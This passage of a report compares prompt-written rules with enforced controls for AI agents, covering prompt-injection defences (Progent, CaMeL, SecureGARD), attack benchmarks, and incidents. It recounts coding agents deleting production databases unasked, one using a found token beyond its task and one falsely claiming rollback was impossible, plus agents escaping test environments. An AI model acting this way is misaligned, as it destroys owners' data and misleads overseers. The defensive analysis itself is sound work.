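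The study supports a modest version of the vendors' claim. An agent can do useful work when it can write only through typed tools, and those tools keep malformed records out. But nobody attacked the system or looked for another route to the records. GPT-5 also wrote the checking code, and the evaluation scored the finished records without testing whether each check enforced its intended rule. If GPT-5 had left out a check, the agent would have received fewer errors. The shop could use a model to draft its preconditions, but someone should then test each one with calls it should reject.

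### When the ontology's rules are wrong

Even a correct translation into code is only as good as the ontology behind it. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) tested this with agents that answer questions by querying UniProt, a large public database of proteins. A program checked each query against the database's published ontology and flagged any that broke a rule. Seven models produced 3,383 answers with a query that the program could check.

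The ontology flagged 18.9% of the wrong answers and 16.8% of the correct ones, so its flags were barely more informative than random ones. Many of the false alarms came from terms that the database used but the ontology did not declare. The ontology also contradicted its own data. For example, it declared one property to be a decimal number, but all 139 of that property's values were whole numbers.

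The wrong answers that passed were often well-formed answers to a different question. Orzechowski and colleagues give the example of an agent that is asked who founded Dublin and looks up who was born there. People can be born in cities, so the query fits the ontology. When they changed the meaning of 245 queries without changing their form, for example by replacing a minimum with a maximum, the published ontology caught none of them.

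Ontologies written by a model varied widely in how many correct answers they flagged. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote three from the same summary of the data, and they flagged 3%, 7% and 24% of correct answers. A company that has a model generate its rules could get a much stricter or looser gate from one attempt to the next.

These agents only read data, and UniProt's ontology was written to describe proteins, not to restrict queries. The error rates therefore don't carry over to a precondition written as a restriction, such as the shop's $500 limit. They are more relevant to a company that plans to compile an existing ontology into a gate. Such a company should first run the rules against its past transactions to see how many legitimate ones they would have refused.

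### Ontology gates under change and under attack

A gate must also handle changes to the ontology. *VirtualSet* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a purchase order that qualifies for approval because its supplier has a valid certificate. The company later changes the ontology so that certificates come from a different source. A query still returns the same order, but the evidence behind the approval is out of date. Zhang's system records which fields and links an approval relied on and rechecks them before the action runs.

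Zhang tested 40 changes to procurement and laboratory ontologies, all of which left the query's answer the same. The system kept 22 approvals and blocked 18. A version that used ordinary SQL with the same authorisation software also kept 22 and blocked 18. This is good evidence for checking an approval again when it is used, but it suggests a company doesn't need an ontology to do so. The experiment did not include an attacker.

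*SecureGARD*, from November 2026, tests an ontology gate against prompt injection. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a payroll file to Dora, and an email supplies an attacker's address with a claim that someone has already verified it. The ontology requires a verified recipient for this action, and text in an email can't count as verification. The gate puts the call on hold, and the agent looks Dora up in the contacts. Her real address is different, so the gate forbids the original call. Holding a call lets an agent finish a legitimate task that a refusal would have ended.

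The researchers tested SecureGARD on AgentDojo and two similar benchmarks, ASB and AgentDyn. No attack succeeded with SecureGARD in place, but the agents usually completed fewer ordinary tasks than they did without it.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without SecureGARD | Successful attacks with it | Ordinary tasks completed without it | Ordinary tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
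| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 27.3% | 0% | 67.4% | 58.8% |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3.8-Flash | 2.8% | 0% | 87.3% | 61.4% |
| ASB, GPT-4o-mini | 49.1% | 0% | 51.7% | 34.8% |
| ASB, Qwen3.8-Flash | 10.5% | 0% | 23.7% | 35.3% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 0% | 46.7% | 20.0% |
| AgentDyn, Qwen3.8-Flash | 2.2% | 0% | 73.3% | 26.7% |

SecureGARD reduced task completion most on AgentDyn, where tasks are more open-ended. With Qwen3.8-Flash, it lowered the rate of successful attacks from 2.2% to zero, but the agent completed nearly two-thirds fewer tasks. A company might accept that tradeoff for bank transfers, but probably not for answering customers' emails.

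The ontology gate also deserves only part of the credit for the zeros. SecureGARD processes what tools return before the model reads it, and this step changed the text in 421 of the 477 attacked AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o-mini. The agent went on to propose an action that served the attacker in only 38 runs. The gate refused or held such an action in 13 runs, while in 26 the agent carried one out but didn't complete the attacker's goal. (Some runs contained several proposals, so these figures overlap.)

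Removing the ontology's checks on the current state raised the attack success rate to 0.21%, or one attack in 477. Removing a simpler rule, that any change must serve the user's original goal or an accepted revision of the plan, raised it to 1.7%, or about eight attacks. None of the ablations removed the processing of tool results, so its share of the effect is unknown. The ontology seems to have mattered more on ASB, where a basic version let 4.3% of attacks succeed with GPT-4o-mini and a version with 24 more rules, learned from AgentDojo, let none succeed.

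The attacks came from the benchmarks' standard protocols and were not designed to get around SecureGARD. An attacker who knew the system would probably target the facts it trusts, for instance by putting a false address in Dora's contact entry before the agent looks her up.

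## Experiments comparing written rules with enforced permissions

Researchers can put the same rule in an agent's prompt or in software that checks the agent's calls, then compare the two on the same task. They have done this for ordinary customer service, where the main risk is careless mistakes by the agent, and for prompt injection, where an attacker tries to misuse the agent.

### Following a company policy

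*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of whether an agent follows a company's rules. The agent works for an airline or an online shop and receives the company's policy as text, along with tools that read and change a database. A second language model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state that a correct agent would have left. The agent fails if it cancels a flight against the policy or refuses a cancellation that the policy allows.

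The benchmark also measures reliability with pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of k attempts. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each independent attempt would succeed four times in a row about 41% of the time. In 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks. When it attempted each of the shop's tasks eight times, it succeeded every time on fewer than a quarter of them.

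A successor, τ²-bench, adds a telecoms company whose customers have their own tools (*MUA-RL*, 2025). In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested newer models on the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench. With the policy only in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 72% of the tasks in all four attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro 48% and GPT 5.4 46%. All three models now have successors, which probably do better.

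*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested customer-service agents that had to fetch the current policy with a tool. The agents fetched it in at least 29 of 30 trials under each design, so their failures don't seem to come from a lack of access to the policy. Limiting the tool to the support role didn't make the agents better at following an easy policy.

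#### Turning the policy into code

IBM researchers tried to enforce such policies outside the model. One of the airline's rules lets customers cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, an economy ticket needs travel insurance that covers the case. The agent must also get the customer's explicit confirmation before it cancels anything. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, describe how their system turns such text into "ToolGuards":

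1. A language model links each statement in the policy to the tool it restricts, and writes examples of requests that comply with it or break it.
2. A model turns the examples into tests, then writes a guard function and revises it until it passes them or runs out of attempts.
3. The guard runs just before the tool does. If the call breaks the policy, the guard blocks it and the agent has to revise its plan.

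An expert can review the output of the first two steps, which matters because GPT-4o found only 77% of the policy passages that applied to each tool. GPT-4.1 wrote the best guards, which passed an average of 82% of 61 hand-written tests when people had done the first step and 75% when a model had. These guards failed more often on requests they should have allowed than on requests they should have blocked.

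Kang and colleagues later compared ToolGuards with their own system, PolicyGuard. In PolicyGuard, a second model reads the whole conversation before each database change and can block the change. The table shows how many tasks agents got right in all four attempts.

| Model | Check outside the agent | Correct refusals, of 24 | Correct changes, of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | None | 18 | 5 |
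| GPT 5.4 | ToolGuards | 21 | 5 |
| GPT 5.4 | PolicyGuard | 24 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 23 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ToolGuards | 24 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PolicyGuard | 24 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 18 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ToolGuards | 19 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PolicyGuard | 24 | 6 |

ToolGuards improved refusals for every model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, they produced one more correct refusal but eight fewer legitimate changes, because they blocked calls that the policy allowed. PolicyGuard caught more violations than ToolGuards while blocking about half as many calls. Kang and colleagues designed PolicyGuard, the winning system. With only 50 tasks, some of the differences for single models could be due to chance, but the pooled results support an overall improvement.

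The results probably differ because the guards can't read the conversation. About two-thirds of the airline's requirements concern steps such as offering insurance or getting the customer's confirmation. When Kang and colleagues hid the conversation from a simpler version of their checker, none of the 104 attempts at a legitimate change succeeded.

An ontology's preconditions would have the same problem, since they read stored objects. The shop could get around it by having the customer click a button that creates a confirmation record. An ordinary precondition can then check for that record, just as it checks for the manager's approval. This is safer than asking a second model, which a dishonest customer could mislead.

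A guard on one tool also can't make an agent carry out a missed step, as Vivint found with its satisfaction surveys. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a checker that turns the policy into a graph of steps, tracks each open request and gives the agent its next step. The checker raised the share of tasks completed in all four attempts by an average of 20 percentage points.

### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (2024) tests agents against instructions that attackers plant in the data. τ-bench has no such attacks, though its customers may ask for things the policy forbids. Researchers also tested AgentCap and SecureGARD on AgentDojo, which simulates an office suite, a bank, a travel service and the chat program Slack. The benchmark began with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases. Each case combines an ordinary task, such as summarising unread emails, with an attacker's goal, such as sending the user's calendar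 to an outside server.

According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the benchmark places the attacker's text where outside data would normally appear, such as the body of an email. Code then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, for example by sending an email or moving money, so the result doesn't depend on another model's judgment. Researchers report the share of attacks that succeed and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes. They need both figures because a defence that blocked every call would stop every attack but also prevent ordinary tasks that need those calls.

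### Progent's rules on tools and arguments

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a control layer that gives an agent a new set of permissions for each task. Suppose a support worker at the shop asks the agent to refund order A-1042 by whatever amount the customer requests in ticket 7730. In simplified notation, the rules might be:

```
company     forbid  IssueRefund  when amount > 500
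this task   allow   ReadEmail    when ticket == 7730
            allow   GetOrder     when order == "A-1042"
            allow   IssueRefund  when order == "A-1042"
```

The company writes the first rule once, and it applies to every task. A language model writes the others from the worker's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside content. Ordinary software then checks each tool call. It applies "forbid" rules before "allow" rules, blocks any call that no rule allows, and returns an error so the agent can try something else.

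Some tasks need permissions that nobody could have predicted, so Progent can change the rules as the agent works:

1. After each call, the model decides whether the call might require new rules. It doesn't yet see what the tool returned.
2. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new set of rules.
3. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions, works out whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones didn't.
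4. If they wouldn't, Progent adopts them automatically. If they would, the change needs approval.

Suppose the customer's email contains a hidden request to refund the chair, order B-2210. If the request misleads the model into proposing a rule for the chair, the solver will classify the change as an expansion, so an attacker can't widen the agent's permissions without someone's approval.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks. On the ASB benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions to imitate a careless user, so the low rates depend on the model writing sensible rules, not on Progent's guarantee against unapproved expansion. The initial rules, without updates, reduced the rate on AgentDojo to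 2.5%. When a careful person reviewed the rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a reviewer would see few requests. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hand-written rules are error-prone and that malicious tool results could lead the model to loosen its restrictions. The solver addresses the second objection only if the reviewer is attentive.

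Like AWS's gateway policies, the rules check a call's arguments, not the company's records, so they can't reliably enforce the shop's price rule. They also can't prevent misuse of the calls they allow.

### CaMeL's labels on data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) keeps outside data away from the model that plans the work. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that it uses two models. The planner sees the user's request but never the contents of emails or files. It writes a short program, which for the worker's request might be:

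```
email  = ReadEmail(ticket=7730)
amount = ask_reader("How much does the customer want?", email, number)
IssueRefund(order="A-1042", amount=amount, reason="damaged desk")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program and calls the tools. The second line uses the other model, the reader, which sees the email but has no tools and must return a number. The hidden request for a refund on the chair may mislead the reader into returning the wrong amount, but the reader can't change the order or add a second refund, because the planner wrote the program before the reader saw the email.

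This separation doesn't protect the amount, so the interpreter also attaches labels to every value. One label lists the value's sources, and the other lists who may read it. The shop's values might have these labels:

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Order number in the program | The worker's request | Anyone |
| Email | The customer | The customer and shop staff |
| Amount | The customer, through the reader model | The customer and shop staff |
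| Fraud score | The shop's database | Shop staff |

A value computed from other values inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the arguments and their labels and allows or blocks the call. The shop's policy could accept an amount of up to $500 from the customer but require the order number to come from a worker or the database. It could also block any text computed from a customer's fraud score from being sent to him, because he isn't one of the score's permitted readers. If the program used the score only to choose between two fixed replies, the interpreter would also have to track what that choice depended on.

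*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes information-flow tracking, a coarser version of this idea. The agent may read any file, but the policy blocks the resulting email once both untrusted text and sensitive data have entered the agent's context. This needs no separate planner, but it can block harmless emails, as can Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file.

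#### What a typed action doesn't record

The source label records whether the order number came from the worker or from a stranger's email, information the shop's preconditions lacked when the agent refunded the chair. Ontologies contain parts of both labels. An action type in Palantir's Ontology can fill in the current user from the login, which fixes the source of that one value. Palantir's markings restrict who may read data, much like CaMeL's list of readers. But a parameter that the model supplies has only a type and a value. With CaMeL's labels, even the careless approved_by parameter would be safe, because a policy could reject any approval that came from an email.

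#### Checking the program before it runs

The company can also inspect the program before it runs. CaMeL checks each call against its policies when the call happens, so a task may fail at its last step for lack of an approval. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the program into a diagram of its possible paths and check every path before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path and can repair the program.

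This method can also find missing steps, which a monitor that only blocks calls can't add. The shop could reject any program that might end without replying to the customer. But the diagram simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe programs.

### Protection and lost tasks

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, compared both defences with a prompt-level instruction, a reminder before each tool result not to follow any instructions in it. They also used stronger attacks than the original benchmark. A separate model rewrote each attack over six rounds, learning only how often the previous versions had worked. This table shows the share of 389 attacks on banking, Slack and travel tasks that succeeded:

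| Model | No defence | Reminder | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 40.4% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7% | 29.6% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 16.5% | 5.9% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

And this one shows the share of 57 ordinary tasks that the agents completed when nobody was attacking them:

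| Model | No defence | Reminder | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 68.4% | 63.2% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 63.2% | 57.9% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 89.5% | 78.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 80.7% | 73.7% | 52.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 68.4% | 63.2% | 40.4% |

Enforcement made a very large difference for the models that are easiest to mislead, and the reminder a small one. But for GPT-5.4-mini, eight attacks succeeded with the reminder, six with Progent and seven with CaMeL, and the model completed no fewer ordinary tasks with the reminder than without it. All seven attacks that got past CaMeL were in the travel tasks. Some attacks in those tasks only try to make the agent recommend a particular hotel, and Shi and colleagues excluded these from their own tests.

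A reminder alone may not be enough for newer models. Six rounds of rewriting take little effort, and Ma and colleagues cite work in which attackers with more resources and full knowledge of a defence defeated many published defences more than 90% of the time. That work didn't test defences that restrict an agent's actions, so it doesn't show how well Progent or CaMeL would resist such attackers.

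Testing with old attacks can also make a new model look safer than it is. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a selection of existing attacks all failed against a recent model, even without a defence, but 17.5% of newly written attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, only 2.5% of the new attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 27.5% of the ordinary tasks. With PromptArmor, which screens the data an agent reads, 7.5% of the new attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of the tasks. A company might reasonably prefer PromptArmor for work where mistakes are easy to undo.

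#### Why the agents lose tasks

Many ordinary requests leave the details to outside data. One of AgentDojo's banking tasks is to pay a bill whose amount and payee appear only in a file. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which recreates the banking tasks with similar labels, treats the contents of every file as untrusted. A policy that accepted only trusted payees would therefore stop an attacker who had altered the bill, but it would also block payment of a genuine bill. Ma and colleagues count 11 of the 16 banking tasks as leaving such details to outside data.

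Requests such as "do everything on my to-do list" are harder still, because the planner has to write its program without reading the list. On the more open-ended AgentDyn, Progent reduced the share of tasks completed from 46.7% to 6.7% with GPT-4o-mini and from 36.7% to 1.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of the researchers behind these tests also built a competing defence, so an independent replication would be useful. But Progent's rules have an obvious difficulty with such tasks, because the model often grants only read-only tools when the request doesn't name an action.

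Someone also has to write the policies. Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL on AgentDyn because each setting would have needed extensive new policies. Progent's model writes most of the rules, but someone then has to judge its requests for more access. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that it is hard to prove much in advance about CaMeL's programs because they are written in Python, and recommends a simpler language designed for security.

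### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system with one agent to coordinate, one to query a database and one to send messages. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An attacker's text in the database ended up in the summary. The first two agents correctly treated that text as data.

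The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treats such requests as trusted. The planner read the attacker's text and added a step that sent the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers had switched off the policies that inspect labels. A rule about who could receive the details might have stopped the message.

Their remedy is to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so that the receiving planner never sees the data. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it on its own, and none with the separate channels. Agents completed fewer ordinary tasks with the remedy, but the loss was smaller with more capable models. A company whose agents call one another through an ontology would need a similar separation, because a typed action limits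 what the second agent can do but doesn't control which text it treats as an instruction.

### What carries over to an ontology

None of these experiments tests an enterprise ontology. The airline in τ-bench comes closest. Its cancellation tool is much like an action type, and ToolGuards are like preconditions, since they can check a reservation's current record. The finding that such checks can't verify what a customer agreed to should therefore apply to enterprise ontologies too. The number of wrongly blocked calls may differ, because a model wrote the guards' code, whereas a company would probably write and test its most important preconditions by hand.

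AgentDojo is less like the shop because its agents are general assistants that can, for instance, send money to any account. A refund agent with three or four typed actions gives an attacker fewer options, and its work is more predictable, so it would probably suffer fewer successful attacks and fail at fewer ordinary tasks. The experiments support moving rules out of the prompt, but they don't show that an ontology is a better place for those rules than an ordinary refund service. To find out, researchers would have to run the same agents, tasks and attacks with both.

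A company could also combine the two approaches. CaMeL's interpreter, rather than the model, could attach each argument's sources to the call, and IssueRefund could require the order number to come from a worker. The ontology would still check the price and the manager's approval.

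## Incidents in which the enforced layer was missing or bypassed

Incidents at real companies have no control group, but they show which protections the companies had and which of them the agent encountered. In two of the best-documented cases, a coding agent deleted a live database despite written rules and without being tricked by an attacker.

### The Replit code freeze

Replit sells an agent that builds software from users' descriptions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent more than a week building an app with it. Fortune (2025) reported from his posts that the agent deleted the app's live database during a "code and action freeze". The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

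The freeze existed only as text in the agent's instructions, which included eleven warnings in capital letters, according to SaaStr's account. Nothing outside the model enforced it, because Replit had no setting that stopped the agent from making changes. The development version of the app also shared a database with the live app, although Lemkin had assumed it had its own. The access that the agent needed for ordinary development was therefore enough to destroy the live data.

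The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). When he tried to impose another freeze the next day, the agent broke it within seconds.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". Within days he announced separate development and production databases, better rollbacks and a planning mode in which users can talk to the agent without letting it change anything. In its account, SaaStr welcomed the separation but doubted that the planning mode was an enforced freeze. An enforced freeze would be a stored setting that only the user can change, with software that blocks the agent's writes while the setting is on.

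Replit's documentation now states that the agent can't modify the production database and reads live data through a read-only copy. The agent can still change the structure of the development database, such as by deleting a column, and publishing the app applies that change to the live database. Replit flags changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves, so the protection for live data depends partly on a user who may not understand databases. If the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm the rename, publishing the app deletes the column's data.

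Some older apps kept sharing databases until Replit shut the shared databases down in June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss. Under Replit's previous hosting arrangement, copying an app also copied its database address, so both apps and their published versions used the same data. Some apps also use an outside database and store its password among their secrets. Replit's restriction covers the production database that Replit manages, so an agent that can use such a password could presumably still write to live data.

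### The PocketOS token

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database in nine seconds, as Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this sequence:

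1. The agent was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software, when it ran into a mismatched credential.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task.
4. It used the token to send Railway the request below, and Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.

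```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The volume held live data. The request was a typed action with a name and one valid parameter, and it came with a genuine token. It would have passed both a type check and a login check, as the $900 refund did. Railway's API didn't enforce a precondition, such as confirmation by a person, and the token's scope was far too wide.

#### The written rules

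Crane had configured the agent with safety rules. When he asked it for an explanation, it quoted a rule never to guess and another against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requested them. Git is a program that manages versions of code, so the second rule, read literally, didn't cover a call to a hosting provider. The model had to infer that the rule also applied to deleting a database, and it stated this only after the deletion.

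News coverage focused on this "confession", in which the agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. Live Science cautions that such text reflects patterns in training data and the conversation, not real understanding. The confession is therefore poor evidence of why the agent acted. But Crane says the rules the agent quoted match Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's, so the agent probably had them in its input when it deleted the volume. He concludes that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing", which is a reasonable conclusion about his own case.

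#### The protection on another path

Railway had an enforced safeguard against accidental deletion, which gave customers 48 hours to undo deleting a volume in the dashboard. Railway's Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Cursor's agent called an older API endpoint, which deleted volumes immediately. Railway's own chat agent also holds destructive changes for the user to review, but Cursor's agent didn't go through it.

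Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit a token's access. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and says Railway never warned him it could do anything else. He says Railway's tokens have no scopes and each one is "effectively root", meaning it has full control. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, or to one project and environment, but concedes that Railway's token page made the broadest option the easiest to choose.

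A staging token would probably have prevented this deletion. But Abdelwahab describes narrower tokens that are limited in where they work, and he doesn't mention any limit on what they can do there. If there is none, a token for managing domains in the live project could still have deleted the live database. Crane needed something closer to a capability, which would have let its holder change only domain settings. Railway does offer finer permissions through OAuth, but for outside applications that act on a user's behalf.

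#### Recovery and repair

The next day, a Saturday, rental companies couldn't find the bookings of customers at the counter. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion.

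Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published a week after the deletion, announced that volumes deleted through the API can now also be restored within 48 hours. This is a better fix than another warning in a prompt because it applies to any client that calls the API, including one with an overly broad token. The agent could still take the database offline, but its owner would have time to restore it. A delay like this works for stored data but wouldn't help the shop after a refund had reached the customer's bank.

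Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which offers a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens. An agent that has the server can still use a forgotten token on the same disk, so Abdelwahab's claim that the server makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

An ontology alone wouldn't have protected PocketOS's reservations. Even if the company had made Reservation an object type and written careful preconditions for every action on it, the reservations would still have been on a storage volume that the agent could delete without running any action type. If the action log was on the same volume, the deletion would have erased the log too.

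### The NGC2 prototype

An organization can also buy software with the right controls and run it without them. The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2) connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. In July 2025 Anduril, which makes drones and military software, won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft. The problems the Army found involved human users and outside software, and the published reports describe weaknesses but no attack.

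On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, described its problems in an internal memo. Stone (2025) quotes the memo in a Reuters report, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need, and no log recorded what they did. The system also hosted outside applications that the Army hadn't assessed, one of which had 25 high-severity flaws in its code. Collins (2025), in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, adds that Chiulli saw a rush to add capabilities without real oversight.

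The Army had rules about who may see classified information. In the prototype, those rules depended on soldiers not opening files they weren't allowed to read, much as a prompt-level instruction depends on the model following it.

Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. A Palantir spokesperson said, "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform." Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said that many of the problems had taken only days or weeks to fix. He thought just one application still had vulnerabilities.

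Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, accused the people behind the leak of bad faith. He also said the first prototype hadn't included all the features of Lattice, Anduril's software. Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) quotes him on what changed: "we turned on all of the features that Lattice already had".

If he is right, the memo and the companies' replies are compatible, because a platform can have no known flaws while a system built on it lets everyone read everything. A buyer could have learned from the product's list of features that it had access controls, but not whether they worked in the prototype. Logging in with a low clearance and trying to open a secret file would have shown that they didn't.

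In Palantir's products, an AI agent can't do more than its user is allowed to do, but if every user is allowed to see everything, that limit doesn't restrict what the agent can see. Logging also depends on configuration, since an action log records nothing until someone turns it on.

The Army's under secretary, Mike Obadal, criticised Chiulli for writing a memo and said officials should raise such concerns in a conversation. A conversation might get problems fixed sooner, but it would leave the next official with no list to check, and the public knows about the missing controls only because Chiulli wrote them down.

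The Army has since expanded the programme. In June 2026 it chose Anduril to lead the system's common data layer, according to DefenseScoop (2026), and Executive Gov reports that Palantir's Foundry will be the cloud part of that layer. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that by August every application went through code scans and technical reviews before entering the system, and that during a recent test, monitoring tools had quarantined an application that behaved unusually. These measures respond to the complaint about unverified software. The public evidence of a fix for the other complaint, about who could see what, comes mainly from statements by Anduril and the Army.

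### Closing the other routes

Other reports describe similar deletions. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* covers an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season. AI companies also disclosed in 2026 that some of their agents had left the test environments built to contain them.

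The Replit agent had a direct connection to the database, and the PocketOS agent had a command shell, a token and a raw API. Adding typed actions beside those routes wouldn't have restrained either agent. A company has to remove each route or put the same check on it. For the shop's refund agent, that might mean:

| Route around IssueRefund | How to remove it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A command shell | Give the agent only its typed tools | Run the shell in a sandbox that can connect only to the control layer |
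| A password for the orders database | Keep it inside the refund service | Give the agent a read-only login |
| The payment company's API key | Keep it where only the refund service can read it | Use a key that can't send money |
| An older refund API | Shut it down | Put the preconditions in code that the old and new APIs both run |
| The staff's web console | Refuse the agent's login there | Have the console call IssueRefund too |

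The last two rows are based on the lesson from Railway's dashboard that a safeguard in one interface protects only the people who use that interface. The shop should therefore put its rules in the software that moves the money.

Most coding agents need a shell, unlike a refund agent, so their practical limit is what the shell can reach. If Crane's token hadn't been on the disk, Railway would have rejected the same command. An ontology is therefore a more convincing control for agents that process orders than for agents that write software, which need many tools outside it.

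The shop can test its setup by starting from the agent's machine instead of the agent's list of tools. An engineer can search the machine for keys and passwords, as the PocketOS agent did, and try a forbidden refund with each one on a test copy of the system. Crane's experience is a good reason to include credentials that someone created for a harmless purpose. Even if the system blocks every forbidden refund, the agent can still do harm through permitted actions.

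### What incident reports leave out

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. One case is enough to show that a written instruction can fail, but a list of cases can't show how often that happens, because nobody knows how many agents did similar work without trouble. Cyera sells security software and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but a neutral list would have the same limitation.

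Both prompt instructions and enforced controls are hard to judge from incident reports, which tend to leave out the cases where they worked. A user has no reason to report that an agent obeyed a code freeze, and a company may not notice when a control layer blocks the deletion of a database. Incident reports therefore can't show how much safer enforced controls are than prompt instructions, and that comparison has to come from experiments. The lack of public disasters on enterprise ontologies is also weak evidence of their safety, since large companies have good reasons to keep their failures quiet.

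Dramatic deletions are also easier to notice than small errors. An agent that changes the wrong booking once a week could do considerable damage over a year without any press coverage.

Early accounts can be wrong about the damage, too. Crane published his while he still believed that three months of reservations were gone. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin's rollback had worked. Much of the detail in both deletion cases comes from an aggrieved customer or a supplier defending its product. The accounts are most reliable where the two sides agree, as Crane and Railway do on the command, the token's broad permissions and the lack of a confirmation step.

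Companies that run agents could supply better numbers by publishing how many calls their control layers check and how many they block. A log of only successful actions, like Palantir's action log, can't provide either figure. The companies would also have to separate the dangerous calls they blocked from legitimate ones blocked by a badly written rule.

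## Misuse through actions the layer permits

Suppose the shop's agent can issue refunds only through IssueRefund, and it refunds $450 on a desk that arrived in perfect condition. The agent may have misread the customer's email, or the customer may have hidden an instruction in it. Training may also have taught the model that generous refunds earn good satisfaction scores, so that it pursues a goal the shop never set. The control layer receives the same call in all three cases and permits it, because $450 is less than the desk's price and needs no approval.

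The cause of the misuse affects which defences work. Tracing an order number to a stranger's email can reveal that an agent was manipulated, but not that it is too generous with honest customers. A limit on the amount works whatever the cause.

### False values of the right type

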